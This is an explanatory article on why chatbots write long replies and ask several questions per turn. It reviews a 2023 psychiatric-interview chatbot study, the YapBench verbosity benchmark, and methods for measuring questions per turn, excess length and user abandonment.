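# Long Replies and Several Questions per Turn in Chatbots, and Their Effect on User Patience

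## How a chatbot composes a turn, and what the user must do with it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most new ones run on large language models, which learn to continue a passage by training on very large collections of text. People use them to plan a holiday, fix a spreadsheet, report a fault to a landlord or answer a clinic's questions before an appointment. Chatbots often add to the user's work by writing more than a request needs. When an operator (the company, clinic or researcher who runs the chatbot) uses one to interview someone, it also tends to add work by putting several questions into a single message.

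Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to interview people about depression. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, they noted that GPT models tend to give long responses and that their own chatbots easily produced many questions in one round. OpenAI is still working on length, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a May update meant to produce fewer overly long replies. They also list a March update meant to cut teasing phrases such as "If you want…".

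The unit for both habits is the turn, which is one message by one party. A chatbot's turn is everything it writes before the user can reply. Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conversational Information Seeking* that dialogue researchers likewise treat all of one speaker's consecutive utterances as a turn. They also warn that many papers on conversational search count a user's message and the system's answer together as one turn. The same twenty messages can therefore make twenty turns or ten, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

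### From the system prompt to the last token

For each reply, the application gives the model one long input. In Chen and colleagues' chatbots, this input combines a set of instructions with the whole conversation so far, in which the user's and the chatbot's messages alternate. The operator writes these instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation begins, and the user usually never sees them.

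OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides operators' instructions into "system" messages, which OpenAI adds, and "developer" messages, which come from whoever built the application. Users may not know that either exists. Someone who receives four questions at once cannot tell whether the operator asked for four, asked for one and didn't get it, or gave no instruction about the number.

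The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out the mathematics, describes the prompt as what the model conditions these predictions on. An instruction to ask one question at a time works like the rest of the input. It makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but doesn't rule any out.

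A chatbot stops writing when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text or when it reaches a fixed limit, say 50 tokens, as *Large language models for mental health* (2024) explains. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that most models learn to produce this token in training, and also mentions limits on time or computation. The end token normally follows a finished message, whereas a limit can cut the text off in the middle of a sentence.

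At the end of each sentence, the end-of-turn marker is one of many possible next tokens. After a complete answer, the most likely token may be that marker, or it may be the first word of another paragraph or of a question such as "Would you like". The generation loop has no step that checks whether the user already has enough information.

Models may plan their replies to some extent, although *Large language models for mental health* (2024) describes them as formulating a response as they go, without first settling what they mean to communicate. Some models now write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, as OpenAI describes, and they can plan there. Models also seem to carry a rough estimate of how much remains to be written, though they have no explicit counter. *How Much is Left* (2026) used the internal states of fairly small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) to fit a simple linear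 predictor of the number of tokens still to come. On ordinary-language data, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a statistical baseline. When a model wrote "Wait", as models do on spotting a mistake, the predicted length jumped by more than 70 tokens on average. In a test on one model and one set of mathematics problems, pushing the internal state along the direction the predictor had found made the replies longer or shorter.

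### Where the habits enter

Chat models learn their style of reply in stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. A model fresh from pretraining has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it hasn't learned to consistently treat a question as a request for an answer. It might answer the question, or it might continue with more questions because the text resembles an exam paper.

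Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards to change its behaviour. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good replies. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on inputs laid out as conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant. The examples also teach the model how long a reply usually runs, whether it opens by restating the request, whether it ends on a question, and where the end marker goes. If the people who wrote the examples preferred replies of four tidy paragraphs, the model will write that way too.

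In a third stage, developers collect several replies to the same request and have people, or sometimes another model, pick the best one. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores how good a reply is. They then adjust the chat model to write replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF is why chat models are as agreeable to use as they are, but it trains them to score well with a reward model that only approximates what people wanted. The chat model also learns anything else the comparisons happened to favour, including length bias, a preference for longer replies that is independent of their quality.

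### Three kinds of question

Chatbots ask questions for different reasons, and it matters a good deal which kind a user is facing.

An interview question asks for information that the conversation is meant to collect. For example, a clinic's chatbot might ask, "How long have you been sleeping badly?" If the user skips the question, the clinic's record will be missing the answer.

A chatbot asks a clarifying question, such as "Is the speech for a wedding or a retirement?", to find out what the user wants before or while it answers. If the user skips the question, the chatbot has to guess. Sometimes guessing is better than asking. Under OpenAI's guidance of October 2025, an assistant asked about popular colleges in Rochester should assume the user means Rochester, New York, and say so, because asking which city would add a turn for little gain. But under the same guidance, the assistant may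 ask first when a user wants help writing a Valentine's card to a husband. The example reply asks three questions in a row, about what the user has in mind, the tone, and any special memories to mention. These are stacked questions, meaning two or more questions in one chatbot turn, all of which the user is expected to answer.

A closing offer proposes more help at the end of a reply, as in "Would you like a table?" The user can ignore it without losing anything, but it can still be annoying. Under OpenAI's guidance, offering further help is acceptable after a plain thank-you but a fault when the user has just said "Talk to you later!"

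These kinds of question differ in purpose, which isn't always clear from the wording. "What is your budget?" is an interview question in a market survey and a clarifying question in a shop. In *What Makes a Question Curious*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in four public collections of conversations into finer categories. Their requests for context ("What topic should this be about?"), repairs of misunderstanding and questions about format would mostly count as clarifying questions, and their "engagement maintenance" ("Would you like me to continue?") largely overlaps with the closing offer. Context requests and engagement maintenance were among the largest groups in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Borah and colleagues were mainly interested in another kind, questions that prompt the user to reflect, such as "What assumptions are you making?",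 which made up only 17–28% of the total. The logs come from older models, so the proportions may well have changed. According to *Is That Clear* (2026), assistants are now beginning to ask clarifying questions before they recommend a product or a trip.

### One request, two replies

Suppose a user writes to a repair service's chatbot, "My dishwasher leaves water in the bottom. What should I check first?" A short reply might be, "Clean the filter first. It sits under the lower spray arm, and a clogged filter is the most common cause of standing water. Did the machine finish its cycle?"

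Here is a longer chatbot reply. "Standing water in a dishwasher is a common problem, and the good news is that you can often fix it yourself. The cause may be a clogged filter, a kinked or blocked drain hose, a faulty drain pump, or a blocked garbage disposal if the two share a pipe. Start with the filter, which sits under the lower spray arm: lift it out, rinse it under warm water and put it back. To narrow things down further, which make and model do you have? How old is the machine? Did it finish its cycle? Would you like a step-by-step guide to testing the drain pump?"

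The short reply has 28 words and calls for a yes or a no. The long one has 105 and doesn't say what to check first, which is what the user asked, until the third sentence. If the short reply would have sufficed, the other 77 words are excess length, meaning the part of a reply beyond the shortest answer that would have been correct, clear and sufficient. But a user who finds the filter clean will want the list of other causes, and the long reply saves that user a turn.

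Reading the reply takes less effort than answering its questions, because a user can skim it, usually without harm. To give the make and model, most people will have to get up and look for a label. To give the machine's age, they will have to remember it or find a receipt. Only the question about the cycle is easy, but a closing offer follows it, so a reply of "yes" could mean either that the cycle finished or that the user wants a guide to drain pumps.

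Real users do leave parts out. In one of the interviews that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot asked in a single turn whether the patient felt tired or drowsy during the day and whether the patient had emotional problems such as anxiety, depression or stress. The patient answered yes, anxiety and stress, and made no mention of tiredness. (The patient had reported getting sleepy at noon one turn earlier, which may be why.)

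Long replies and multiple questions can also occur separately, so reducing one does not by itself reduce the other. A reply can run to a page without asking anything, and "Name? Age? Any allergies?" asks three questions in four words.

### What patience means

Operators worry about long replies and several questions per turn because users run out of patience. User patience is how much reading and answering a user will do before skipping questions, replying carelessly or leaving. This definition is based on behaviour, not on how irritated the user feels, so a system can look for signs of patience in the record of the conversation.

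Asking people how many questions they would answer is a poor substitute for observing how many they do answer. In a product-search study reported in *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers answered an average of 9 questions per product but afterwards said they would be willing to answer 6. The two measures were closer in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), where users answered a median of 7 questions and about half said they would answer between 6 and 10. But crowd workers are paid, which gives them a reason to continue that ordinary customers lack, so even the observed numbers probably overstate how many questions customers would answer.

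The number of questions users will answer also depends heavily on how much effort each answer takes. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), questions took a median of 5 seconds to answer, and people answered a median of 12. Bad questions presumably wear users down faster than good ones. In *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search*, Wang and Ai (2022) gave simulated users two separate limits. Patience was the number of questions a user would answer regardless of quality, and tolerance was the number of bad questions a user would put up with before leaving. The distinction is sensible, but Wang and Ai assumed the limits rather than measuring them in real users.

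Leaving is the easiest sign of impatience to see, but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because many people leave once the conversation has met its purpose. Only leaving before then is abandonment. *Worth the Wait* (2026) reports that 23% of conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors knowingly test models, had a second question. The other 77% can't all have been abandoned. Slower first answers lowered the share with a second question by about two percentage points for each step on a logarithmic scale of slowness, which does look like an effect of limited patience.

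In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 participants each tried to get an image generator to reproduce a set of pictures. An assistant asked up to 15 clarifying questions per picture, one at a time, and participants could ask for the result whenever they liked. The median number of answers was three.

Pranav M R and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one they had trained to ask more informative questions. People gave the trained model fewer answers, 2.8 on average against 4.9, and got better pictures. They also read and wrote more, which a count of questions alone would have missed. After statistical adjustment, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, and the average exchange came to 267 words against 195, although it took less time. The researchers suspect that participants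 moved on to the picture once they felt they had told the assistant enough, so the lower number of answers does not show that the trained model tired people sooner.

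## The 2023 psychiatric chatbot study that tied questions per turn to impatience

In a study published in May 2023, Chen and colleagues tried to build two chatbots, one that could interview patients as a psychiatrist does and one that could play the patient. Questions per turn was a minor part of the study. It was one of several automatic measures of the doctor chatbot's style, and they argue for it in three sentences of an appendix.

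Seven psychiatrists advised on the design and recommended keeping to depression. They agreed with the researchers that the doctor chatbot should ask about all the key symptoms, follow up on what the patient tells it, and show empathy. Each of these aims gives a chatbot a reason to write or ask more, but none concerns how much to ask at once, which became an issue only when the team tried out a first version.

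### Three versions of the system prompt

For Version 1, the team prompted OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to play a psychiatrist and hold a diagnostic conversation based on the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The chatbot asked about almost all the symptoms at once, which the team thought could overwhelm a patient. It also reached a diagnosis in fewer than five turns. The two faults are probably related, since asking about most symptoms at once left the chatbot with few further questions.

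Version 2 added two sentences to the prompt. One listed eight subjects to cover, including sleep, appetite, self-harm and the patient's history. The other was "Please only ask one question at a time." The researchers reported that the chatbot now followed the prompt, but went through the list mechanically and seemed indifferent to the answers. If a patient mentioned feeling down, the psychiatrists wanted it to ask how long this had been going on before moving to the next symptom.

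Version 3, the final prompt, described the psychiatrist as "empathetic and kind" and kept the sentence about asking one question at a time. It had instructions to ask follow-up questions about the duration, causes and specific manifestations of symptoms, and to offer understanding, support and encouragement. It also included examples of both, because without them the chatbot asked superficial questions and thanked the patient for answering.

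The patient chatbot had a similar habit of listing all its symptoms at once, so its prompt limited it to one per round. Later instructions, about speaking colloquially and resisting the doctor, stopped working after the first few rounds, so the team attached a short reminder, invisible to the user, to each new message. Chen and colleagues describe no such reminder for the doctor chatbot. Its one-question rule stayed at the top of a conversation that ran to two dozen turns, which may be partly why the chatbot didn't keep to it.

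### Four chatbots and fourteen raters

For the main experiment, the team compared four doctor chatbots. D1 used the full version 3 prompt, D2 used the same prompt without the empathy instructions, and D3 used it without the list of subjects. D4 had no such prompt. It was CPT, an earlier Chinese language model, fine-tuned on a dataset of depression consultations, also named *D4*, from Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022). The dataset holds 1,339 Chinese conversations between trained actors playing doctors and patients, and psychiatrists screened the conversations for realism. The actors playing doctors wrote short messages, averaging 16.6 tokens.

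The prompts for D2 and D3 appear to be swapped in the appendix's table, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse them. The prompt printed beside D2 has the empathy instructions but no list of subjects, and the one beside D3 has the list but no empathy instructions. Chen and colleagues describe the two chatbots the opposite way in two other places, and the results fit those descriptions. D2 covered far more subjects than D3, and its patients rated it lower for empathy.

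Fourteen volunteers aged 18 to 31, found through online advertisements, completed the experiment. On the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, four had no depression, three had mild depression, four moderate and three severe. Each volunteer talked to all four chatbots in random order and rated them from 1 to 4 on fluency, empathy, expertise and engagement. An engaging chatbot held the patient's attention and made the patient want to keep talking. The team drew on similar ratings by Yao and colleagues, who had found that a CPT chatbot beat a rule-based one on "engagingness" by 20 comparisons to 11, so D4 was a strong competitor by 2022 standards.

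After the last conversation, the website prompted participants to adjust their scores so that no two chatbots had the same score on the same quality. With four chatbots and four possible scores, each participant should have used 1, 2, 3 and 4 once for each quality, making the average across the chatbots 2.5. The published average is 2.80 for engagement and 3.1 to 3.2 for the other three qualities. Either many participants didn't comply or the published scores are from before the adjustment.

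### How many questions each chatbot asked

The table gives the results on questions and length. Symptom recall is the share of the topics needed for a diagnosis that the chatbot asked about. Symptom precision is the share of the symptoms it asked about that the patient had, so a low figure means the patient often answered "no". The third row is an estimate from the first two.

| | D1 (full prompt) | D2 (no empathy instructions) | D3 (no list of subjects) | D4 (fine-tuned) |
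|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per turn | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Turns | 25.64 | 24 | 22.71 | 40.93 |
| Questions in the whole conversation (estimate) | 41 | 46 | 28 | 38 |
| Length of a chatbot turn | 56.84 | 57.13 | 53.75 | 14.36 |
| Length of a patient's turn | 8.68 | 10.34 | 8.16 | 4.87 |
| Engagement (1 to 4) | 2.50 | 3.21 | 2.86 | 2.64 |
| Symptom recall | 58.93% | 66.07% | 38.10% | 61.90% |
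| Symptom precision | 72.40% | 71.93% | 92.24% | 49.61% |

Multiplying the average number of turns by the average number of questions per turn gives only a rough estimate of the total number of questions, because long conversations may have more or fewer questions per turn than short ones. Suppose one conversation has 10 turns with three questions each and another has 40 turns with one question each. The averages are 25 turns and two questions per turn, which multiply to 50, but the conversations contain 30 and 40 questions, an average of 35. The product is exact only if the researchers pooled all the conversations and divided total questions by total turns, and Chen and colleagues do not describe how they averaged. They also do not define a turn. If they counted both parties' messages, the estimated totals fall by half, to about 21, 23, 14 and 19.

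Even so, the estimates show that D4 asked nearly as many questions as D1 and more than D3, which can't be seen from the questions-per-turn row. D4 averaged less than one question per turn because it spread them over 41 turns. A patient who dislikes being asked several questions at once might prefer D4, while one who wants to finish quickly might well prefer D2, which asked 46 questions in 24 turns.

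The low count for D3 also had a drawback. With no list to work through, it asked about 38% of the subjects needed for a diagnosis, against 66% for D2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its diagnoses may not have been comprehensive enough. But D3 had the best scores for fluency, empathy and expertise, and it judged the severity of the patient's depression correctly most often, 55.56% of the time against 36.36% for D1 and 18.18% for D2. With 14 participants, those percentages must be 5 of 9, 4 of 11 and 2 of 11. Several conversations apparently produced no scorable verdict, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence.

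The difference in length is much larger than the difference in questions. Each of the three prompted chatbots wrote turns about four times as long as D4's. Chen and colleagues do not give the unit, which may be Chinese characters. By the same rough multiplication, a patient read about 590 units over a whole conversation with D4 and between 1,200 and 1,500 with each of the others.

### Where the impatience comes from

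In their appendix, Chen and colleagues begin their case for counting questions with the length of GPT models' replies. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the source for that point, mentions it only in passing, about chatbots whose turns averaged only 17 to 23 words. Chen and colleagues then blame the many questions in one round for "making patients become impatient to answer them". They therefore calculate "avg question num", the average number of questions per round, and state that "a lower value of this metric indicates a better user experience".

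The study cites no source for its claim that many questions make patients impatient, and it did not measure impatience. Its four ratings did not cover irritation or effort either. The claim most likely comes from the team's reaction to version 1. That reaction deserves some weight, because psychiatrists know how patients behave in an interview, and a message asking about nearly every symptom of depression would plausibly put people off. But no patient in the experiment used version 1, and the chatbots they did use averaged between 0.92 and 1.9 questions per turn. Even if the team's judgement about asking the whole checklist at once is sound, it may give an operator very little evidence about whether two questions are worse than one.

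The results also don't show whether anyone quit. Chen and colleagues describe the 14 volunteers who completed the entire process, which came to about 113 turns across the four chatbots, but they do not report how many people started. The averages would exclude anyone who lost patience and left, which is the group the claim is about.

### What the ratings can and can't show

Engagement is the closest thing to a measure of patience in the data, and the scores run counter to the claim. D2 asked the most questions per turn and had the highest engagement score, 3.21, while D4 asked the fewest and scored 2.64. If more questions per turn reliably made patients impatient, and impatient patients wanted to stop talking, we would expect something closer to the reverse.

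The chatbots differed in more than their question counts, so the results don't show that patients like being asked several questions at once. D1, which had the lowest engagement score, kept repeating phrases such as "I understand your feelings", and Chen and colleagues think this made it seem to be working from a template. D2 had no empathy instructions, so it had fewer such phrases to repeat. Its patients may have liked hearing less sympathy and tolerated the extra questions.

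The sample is also very small. With 14 raters, averages of 3.21 and 2.50 correspond to totals of 45 and 35 points, so five people who each rated D2 two points above D1 would account for the entire gap. The ratings table doesn't include a measure of spread, so a reader can't tell whether the preference for D2 was widespread or came from a few people.

Chen and colleagues also treat the length of patients' replies to D2, the longest for any of the chatbots, as a sign of engagement. But patients who have to answer more questions will write more. Dividing the length of the patients' turns by the number of questions per turn gives about 5.4 units per question for both D1 and D2, so the longer replies to D2 may only reflect the extra questions. Patients did not consistently answer more fully when they faced fewer questions. The figure was 6.7 for D3 but only 5.3 for D4, which asked the fewest questions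 per turn.

D3's results offer some support for the claim. It asked the fewest questions per turn of the three prompted chatbots, and patients rated it above the other two on every quality except engagement, where it came second to D2. The researchers took its low count as a mark of professional skill, and thought its patients felt better understood because the questions were more flexible. That guess seems reasonable, but removing the list of subjects from D3's prompt changed several things, including the question count. A proper test would keep the content of the interview the same and vary only the number of questions per turn.

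### An instruction without a before and after

All three prompted chatbots were instructed to ask one question at a time, but all three averaged more than one per turn. This seems inconsistent with the report that version 2 satisfied its prompt. Version 2 may have followed the rule, and the instructions added later may have made the chatbots less likely to follow it. The figures can't confirm this because the experiment included neither version 1 nor version 2. Without a count for version 1, nobody can calculate how far the instruction reduced questions per turn, though it presumably helped a good deal, since version 1 asked about almost everything at once.

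The results from the three chatbots suggest that the rest of a prompt affects how well a chatbot follows an instruction to ask one question at a time. All three prompts gave that instruction in the same sentence, but the chatbots averaged 1.22, 1.6 and 1.9 questions per turn. D3, the only one without a list of subjects, had the lowest average. Having to cover eight subjects in full conflicts with asking about one thing at a time, so the model may have compromised by asking two questions in some turns.

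Some of the extra questions may be harmless. In one published example, the doctor chatbot asks how the patient has been sleeping, then whether they have had trouble falling asleep, woken too early or slept poorly. The second question mostly explains the first, and the patient answers both by writing that the quality of their sleep was poor. Chen and colleagues do not explain whether they counted such a pair as one question or two. If they counted two, a chatbot could score 1.9 by nearly always asking about one subject at a time and clarifying the question, which would burden the patient much less than two unrelated questions.

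### Human psychiatrists, then and since

Eleven psychiatrists, two of them still graduate students, also took part in the study, but they interviewed the patient chatbots rather than human patients. Their turns averaged about 17 units, less than a third as long as those of D1, D2 or D3. They asked more often exactly how a symptom showed itself, and they expressed empathy less often than the chatbots prompted to do so. The patient chatbots wrote about 40 units per turn, where human patients had written 5 to 10, so GPT-3.5 wrote at length both as doctor and as patient. Chen and colleagues intended the psychiatrists' behaviour as an upper bound for the doctor chatbots, but they don't report how many questions the psychiatrists asked per turn. A reader therefore can't tell whether 1.22 or even 1.9 is more than a psychiatrist would ask.

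A newer comparison found a smaller gap in length. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, had six clinicians and OpenAI's GPT-4o interview the same simulated patients. The clinicians' messages averaged 15.6 words and GPT-4o's averaged 22.2. The clinicians asked no question in 9% of their messages, and sometimes drew people out by other means. An automatic count put GPT-4o's share at 2%, but on inspection each of those messages contained a question after a greeting or an acknowledgement, so GPT-4o asked something in every message. Shi and colleagues counted messages with and without questions, not questions per message, and simulated patients can't become impatient, so the study neither supports nor undermines the impatience claim.

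Builders of psychiatric interview chatbots still write the one-question rule into their prompts. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect depression by talking to personas. Its prompt requires one question at a time and messages of two to four sentences. The same rule allows a single question to cover two or three related topics, so a chatbot could score 1.0 on questions per turn while asking for three answers. *MIND* (2026), which presents a psychiatric consultation agent, includes a sample consultation where the doctor asks in one turn whether the trouble has been there most days and how much school or seeing friends has changed. The patient answers both questions and volunteers that they don't drink.

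Observing real patients would be a better guide than either example, and Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. Their voice chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, interviewed 30 adults with suspected dementia, and a team member sat in on every interview and noted how people reacted. The team had first tried mostly yes-or-no questions on five earlier participants, who answered with little more than a yes or a no, so it rewrote the questions to begin with open ones. The published script still sometimes covers several topics in one question. For example, a patient who reports no memory problems then hears a single question about misplacing things, relying on notes, trouble with recent memory and repeating questions.

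## How to measure length, questions per turn and lost patience

The Alzheimer's interviewer that Breithaupt and colleagues built could ask about four kinds of memory trouble in one sentence with one question mark. A program that counts question marks would score that turn as 1, even though a patient would have to consider four things to answer it properly. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a question before they calculate the average number per turn.

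### What counts as a question

Counting question marks is easy, and two analysts will get the same number. In Chinese or Japanese text, their script also has to look for the full-width mark. But the number of question marks can be higher or lower than the number of questions.

Counting question marks misses requests that have none, such as "Tell me about your sleep" or "I'll need your order number." An alternative is to label what each sentence does. *Amulet* (2025), which uses language models to label the messages in a conversation, separates yes-or-no questions, open questions and choices between alternatives from requests and instructions. An analyst using these labels should check the requests by hand to separate those that seek an answer, like the two above, from those that seek an action, such as "Send me the file." The labels can also vary slightly between runs on the same conversation,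 so it is worth running the model twice and comparing the counts.

Question marks also appear where the user has nothing to answer, and these don't belong in the count. A chatbot may answer its own question, as in "Why does this happen? Usually because the filter is clogged." Or it may draft an email to the user's landlord that contains three questions. Closing offers should be counted separately, since a user can safely ignore them. The long dishwasher reply quoted earlier has four question marks, three for clarifying questions and one for a closing offer.

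Questions are hardest to count when one sentence lists several items. In the sleep exchange from Chen and colleagues' appendix, the doctor chatbot asks an open question about sleep, then a second question that names three possible problems. In its next turn, it asks about the patient's recent diet and weight, then about loss of appetite, binge eating or weight fluctuations, and the patient replies "No." The table shows the number of questions in each turn under three counting rules.

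| Rule | Sleep turn | Diet turn | Questions per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count question marks | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Count subjects | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Count every item that could have its own answer | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The same two turns score from 1.0 to 4.5, depending on the rule. That range is far wider than the gap between any two chatbots in the psychiatric study, so comparing papers that used different rules is of little use. Even the second rule requires judgement. Diet and weight count as one subject here because Chen and colleagues put weight and appetite in a single category, but another clinic might separate them.

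Some builders now write the strictest rule into the prompt. *DIPSY* (2026), which tests language models as psychiatric interviewers, instructs the doctor to ask about "exactly ONE thing". This rules out asking about several symptoms, or several attributes of one symptom, in the same question. Both of the turns above would break that rule, even though the chatbot that produced them was told only to ask one question at a time.

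A sensible compromise for an operator is to count question marks automatically in every conversation and count separately answerable items by hand in a sample of a few hundred turns. The automatic count shows whether anything has changed since last month, while the hand count is closer to the work the user has to do. Two people should count part of the sample independently and report how often they agreed. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, a study of a voice chatbot that interviewed 15 students about their use of AI, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label all 428 of the chatbot's turns and settle every disagreement by discussion. This probably produced good labels, but they did not calculate how often the two agreed before the discussion, so readers can't tell how difficult the judgements were.

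### The formula, and two figures to report with it

Once the rule is fixed, the calculation for one conversation is simple:

questions per turn = questions in all the chatbot's turns ÷ number of the chatbot's turns

An analyst can average questions per turn across conversations in two ways. In the earlier example, one conversation had 30 questions in 10 turns and the other had 40 in 40. Averaging the two conversations' rates gives 2.0, while dividing the total of 70 questions by the total of 50 turns gives 1.4. The first method gives each conversation the same weight, which suits a study of what users experience, while the second gives longer conversations more weight. Either is defensible if the analyst says which one they used.

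The average number of questions per turn should be reported alongside the share of turns with two or more questions, because the average hides how the questions are distributed. A chatbot that asks one question in each of ten turns averages 1.0, and so does one that asks five questions in each of two turns and none in the other eight. The share of turns with two or more questions is 0% for the first chatbot and 20% for the second. This difference matters if users are put off by several questions in one turn, since only the second chatbot would have that effect.

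The average number of questions per turn can hide how often a chatbot asks several at once. Zhang and colleagues found two or more questions in 66 of the 428 turns and a single question in another 164. Even if each of those 66 turns had three questions, the average would be only 0.85 per turn, below the one question at a time that the chatbot was instructed to ask. Yet 28.7% of the turns with any questions had more than one. The average is low because in many turns the chatbot only acknowledged what the participant had said.

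The share also depends on the denominator. Those 66 turns are 28.7% of the turns with a question but 15.4% of all turns, and readers may confuse the two figures if the denominator isn't given. Some of the 66 turns are probably harmless. In one published turn, the chatbot asks for thoughts on how AI might enter the workplace and then asks whether the participant can imagine it changing jobs in their field. The second question mostly rewords the first, but a rule that counts both still gives the turn two questions.

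The total number of questions is the other figure to report, because a chatbot can lower its average by spreading the same questions over more turns, as the fine-tuned chatbot in the psychiatric study did. Text can be spread in the same way. In *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 two prompts for playing a doctor, one of which pushed it to ask up to ten questions. On one set of exam cases, that version averaged 9.17 turns with a length of 15.94 each, and the other averaged 4.58 turns with a length of 30.29. The second version's turns were nearly twice as long, but the patient would read about the same amount over the whole consultation, roughly 139 units of text compared with 146 for the first.

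### Raw length and excess length

The simplest measure of length is the number of words in a reply. It is useful for tracking cost and spotting sudden changes, but it can't show whether a reply is too long. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compared five models with physicians on questions from real patients. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, but GPT-5 also had the best correctness score of the five models, so some of the extra words may have been useful. Llama 3.3 also wrote far more than the physicians, averaging 323 words, but had the worst score.

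Excess length does, but only if someone first works out how long the reply needed to be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, did this for a benchmark called YapBench, which they published in January 2026. They wrote 304 prompts in English for which a very short answer is enough, and for each they wrote a baseline, the shortest sufficient answer. The prompts come in three categories:

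- 60 are empty of content or too vague to act on, such as ":):):)" or "fix this". The baseline is a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement.
- 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*. The baseline is "George Orwell".
- 118 ask for one line of code or one command. The baseline is that line and nothing else.

The score for one reply, the YapScore, is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

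YapScore = max(0, reply length − baseline length)

Borisov and colleagues score a reply by how many characters longer it is than a baseline answer. The baseline for counting the lines in a file is a 14-character command, so a 173-character reply that explains the command before and after giving it scores 159. A reply shorter than the baseline scores 0, not a negative number, so a curt reply to one prompt can't cancel a rambling reply to another. They count characters because each company's models divide text into tokens differently, and they leave out formatting symbols and any hidden reasoning that the provider reports separately.

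They then take the median score in each category and average the three medians to get the model's YapIndex. The median keeps a few enormous replies from dominating the score, and averaging by category stops the larger categories from counting for more. They tested 76 models, six of which appear below. All figures are in excess characters.

| Model | Vague prompts | Facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
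|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| gpt-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| gpt-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| glm-4.5 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 | 1427 |

Of the 76 models, gpt-3.5-turbo, from 2023, ranked first. But it differs from gpt-5.2 by only 64 characters, or about a dozen words, and nearly nine-tenths of that gap comes from the vague prompts. On the fact and code prompts, the two models are within 14 characters of each other.

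The benchmark's baselines are most open to dispute for vague prompts. Given only "42", gpt-5.2 mentioned the joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and invited the user to say if they meant something else. A short clarifying question would have scored better. The scoring rests on the assumption that users prefer such a question to a good guess followed by an invitation to correct it. Many people would agree, but this is not a finding about users. The scoring also rewards reducing one habit at the expense of the other, since a chatbot that replaces a long guess with "What do you need help with?" reduces its excess length but asks more questions per turn.

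Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for the 57 models whose dates they had. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. If the models were independent of one another and there were no trend, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that chatbots are getting wordier on simple requests. The evidence for large differences between models is much stronger, since the last model in the table has an index more than sixty times the first's.

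YapBench has other limits. Each prompt stands alone with no system prompt, whereas an operator's chatbot has a long one and is usually partway through a conversation. The study didn't check whether replies were correct, on the grounds that nearly any current model can answer questions as easy as naming the largest planet. That is reasonable for these prompts, but on harder ones a short wrong answer would get a perfect score. Because every prompt calls for brevity, the benchmark also can't detect a model that is too brief when a user needs detail. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that require longer answers as a control.

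The published scores cover models available by the end of 2025. Borisov and colleagues maintain a live leaderboard for later models, but an operator would learn more by applying the method to their own chatbot. The operator would take perhaps fifty real requests, have two people agree on the shortest sufficient answer to each, and discard any request on which they can't agree. They would then compare the length of the chatbot's replies with the length of the agreed answers. The median describes a typical reply, but the operator should also report the 90th percentile, because users may well remember the one reply that filled three screens.

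### Signs of lost patience

Both of those measures describe the chatbot. Researchers have to infer user patience from what users do, and each available sign could have another cause.

**Abandonment** matters most to an operator, who has to define a finished conversation before looking at the data. An interview is finished when the list of required answers is complete. Completion is harder to define for a general assistant, because satisfied users seldom say so. Short conversations are normal. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of one exchange for Perplexity, a search assistant, and three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in a collection of conversations that users had shared. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 episodes in which people sought advice ended with no further message from the user about the purchase. Some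 of those users may have bought the product and others may have given up, but the logs don't distinguish between them.

Counting any second message as a sign of continued interest would overstate that interest by 28%. In 23 of the 67 episodes, the user wrote at least twice somewhere in the conversation, but a later message concerned the same purchase in only 18.

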